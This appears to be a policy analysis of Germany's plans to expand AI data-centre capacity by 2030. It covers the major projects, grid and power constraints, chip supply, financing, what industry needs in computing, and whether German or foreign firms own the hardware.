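The Munich centre has a small power capacity but is large by German standards. Before it opened, the biggest known commercial AI centre in the country had 512 AI chips, according to Borderstep. The research supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich has about 24,000, but it mainly serves scientists. When Telekom's plans became public, Bitkom (2025) said Germany needed more data centres for AI and cloud computing.

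The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €11 billion in Lübbenau. In November, the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the starting date.

The gigafactory is behind schedule. In March the government expected EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, to choose up to five sites in the summer. At the end of July the partnership was still preparing the call for bids. In November Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, the news agency Xinhua reported. Telekom, the Schwarz Group and the web hosting company Ionos showed interest in 2025. If a German bid wins, the federal government will support it by guaranteeing to buy computing time.

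Munich, Lübbenau and a gigafactory would together provide around 400 megawatts, a quarter of the 1,590 that the target requires. The gigafactory would add less if the winning bid used a site already in the table. Nierstein would bring the total to just over half the target if all of its capacity served AI. The rest has to come from Dummerstorf or from the big cloud companies, which do not publish how much AI equipment they install in Germany. Borderstep counted nearly 5,500 megawatts of announced projects of all kinds, but stressed that it was unclear whether companies would build them.

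The clearest sign of progress is investment in data centres, which Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), published on 3 November, puts at a record €23.5 billion for the year, 57 per cent more than in 2025. It estimates the centres' electricity use at about 23 TWh, up only 8 per cent. That suggests the stock of computers in operation has not yet grown much faster than before, though electricity use lags behind construction because a new centre may take a year or two to fill up.

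#### The declaration with Nvidia

On 19 October the federal government and Nvidia signed a joint declaration of intent at the Invest in Germany Summit in Berlin. It covers advanced AI models for "industrial physical AI", as Daws reported in *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (2026). Physical AI means systems that perceive and act in the real world, such as robots. This fits German industry well, but an agreement on models does not add data-centre capacity. The declaration is better listed as a political commitment than as a data-centre project, since a declaration of intent normally does not oblige either side to spend money.

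### What could hold the expansion back

A shortage of grid connections is probably the biggest obstacle to the plan. The Frankfurt area has more than a third of Germany's data centre capacity because banks and an important internet exchange are there, but it is running short of land and power. This pushes new projects towards places like Brandenburg, which had 44 megawatts of capacity in 2025 and 888 megawatts of announced projects.

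The government changed a regulation at the end of 2025 so that battery projects could not block grid connections for years. In an April 2026 speech published by the Bundesregierung (2026), the digital ministry said that speculative applications would go to the back of the queue. That should help serious builders quickly, since it requires no new power lines. But the Rhein-Zeitung reported in November that the grids could hardly keep up with demand.

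Power prices matter, but perhaps less than the industry suggests. The government admits that German prices are in the upper third internationally. An AI centre with 100 megawatts of computing capacity, a load of 70 per cent and a cooling overhead of 20 per cent uses about 740 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a price difference of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs it €37 million a year. Its nearly 60,000 AI chips, at an assumed €35,000 each, cost €2 billion, or €400 million a year if they last five years. An operator therefore loses much more by leaving chips idle while waiting for a grid connection than by paying German electricity prices.

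Efficiency rules are also in dispute. In March the government promised "more pragmatic" limits on the energy that a data centre uses beyond its computers. In July it told The Left that its new energy efficiency bill would make the limit stricter. In September Bitkom (2026) asked for changes to the bill, calling for practicable requirements and common European rules. Tighter limits save electricity that the grid badly needs, but operators who rent out space reasonably object that a half-empty building performs badly through no fault of their own.

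Another 1,590 megawatts would power around 900,000 AI chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so German buyers have to compete with American cloud companies that place much larger orders. The government supports European AI chips through a joint EU programme and wants some of them used in the gigafactories. They are unlikely to supply much of the capacity by 2030, and the government says that European chips can hardly compete with "quasi-monopolies".

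Financing looks difficult but possible. The Lübbenau data centre costs about €55 million per megawatt. At that price, the 1,590 megawatts would cost nearly €90 billion over five years, or about €17 billion a year. Total investment in German data centres reached a record €23.5 billion in 2026, so companies would have to keep spending at that level and put most of it into AI. They will get little direct help, because there is no federal subsidy programme specifically for private data centres. The budget offers up to €5 million in 2026 for a European project on distributed computing, and the draft for 2027 provides €80 million. Reaching the target therefore depends on private investors, who can pull back if there are too few customers.

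### What kind of computing a factory needs

Merz was right when he said on 20 April that large computing capacity and language models are not enough. How much they help depends on what a manufacturer wants to compute.

Training a large general-purpose model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Hardly any manufacturer does this. A machine builder is more likely to train an existing model further on its own data, or to train a small one from scratch. Training a model to spot scratches on plastic casings takes a good collection of pictures and perhaps one powerful workstation. Even eight modern AI chips draw less than 20 kilowatts, and a firm can rent them for a few days.

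Training is also the easiest kind of computing to do abroad. A manufacturer in Stuttgart can use a model trained in Finland as easily as one trained in Frankfurt. The government acknowledges in the strategy that companies build training centres where power is cheap and plentiful, which is a reason not to expect many of the largest ones in Germany.

Manufacturers will use central data centres mostly for inference, the running of a finished model. For example, an engineer might ask a language model to draft a manual, a planner might simulate a new production line, or a software agent might work through supplier contracts for hours. According to Bitkom, one in four companies used AI services from the cloud in late 2025, and nearly half will do so within five years. Agents need far more computing than short questions to a chatbot, so demand could rise much faster than the number of users. Factories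 will need some of the new capacity for this, but they share it with banks, hospitals and other users.

The systems that control machines usually need a computer in the plant. A camera that stops a robot arm has to react within a fraction of a second every time, even if the internet connection fails. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels 300 kilometres and back in about 3 milliseconds, but the equipment along the way adds delays that nobody can fully predict, so engineers would not rely on a distant computer to protect workers. A small industrial computer with an AI chip may draw 100 watts, so a million of them would need 100 megawatts, about 6 per cent of the planned increase. Equipment built into machines would probably not count towards the target anyway.

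The German government makes similar distinctions. It writes that industrial AI mainly needs more inference capacity, that delay-sensitive applications need widely distributed computers, and that future demand for large AI capacity remains "unclear". But the target counts every megawatt the same, whether it is used to train a chatbot or to plan shifts in a steelworks.

Supporters of a large expansion argue that Germany should build before the demand is certain. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) call AI computing capacity a basic condition for remaining competitive and sovereign, because leading countries will give AI more and more work. Their think tank, KIRA, estimates that Germany will need 4.2 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, twice the government's target for 2030. The government cautions that such studies give few details of their assumptions. But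 AI has improved so quickly in 2026 that a high estimate is no longer easy to dismiss, and if a country waits for proof of demand, others may take the chips and grid connections first.

A factory would first notice a shortage of computing capacity when its cloud provider raised prices or put it on a waiting list. Quadrupling Germany's capacity will not help a firm that sees no use for AI or lacks the staff and data to use it.

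### Who owns the hardware

A data centre can stand in Frankfurt and have a German owner while American companies control most of the servers inside it. More than half of German capacity is in colocation centres, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The main tenants behind the growth are international cloud companies. According to Borderstep, they have built hardly any data centres of their own in Germany, unlike in many other countries, but cloud services already take up 49 per cent of capacity.

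The government points out that non-European cloud companies are also subject to the laws of their home countries, some of which apply abroad. An American authority might be able to demand a manufacturer's valuable process data from an American cloud company even when the server is in Germany. Switching providers later is also difficult, because a firm that has built its software around one provider's services may have to rewrite much of it.

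The Telekom and Schwarz centres reduce dependence on foreign operators, since German companies run them and are governed by European law. But the centres still depend on foreign chips, which in Munich come from Nvidia. A trade dispute could stop the supply of new chips and perhaps of software updates, though the installed chips would not stop working overnight. The October declaration may give German firms better access to Nvidia's technology while tying them more closely to a supplier they already find hard to replace.

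Merz asked for sovereign access to every part of the AI supply chain, but the capacity targets do not measure that. The government would meet its goal even if American companies supplied all of the additional 1,590 megawatts. In its strategy, the government welcomes foreign investors but says it mainly wants to strengthen German and European firms. To show whether it does, it would need to publish how much of the new capacity European companies operate and how much of that manufacturers rent.
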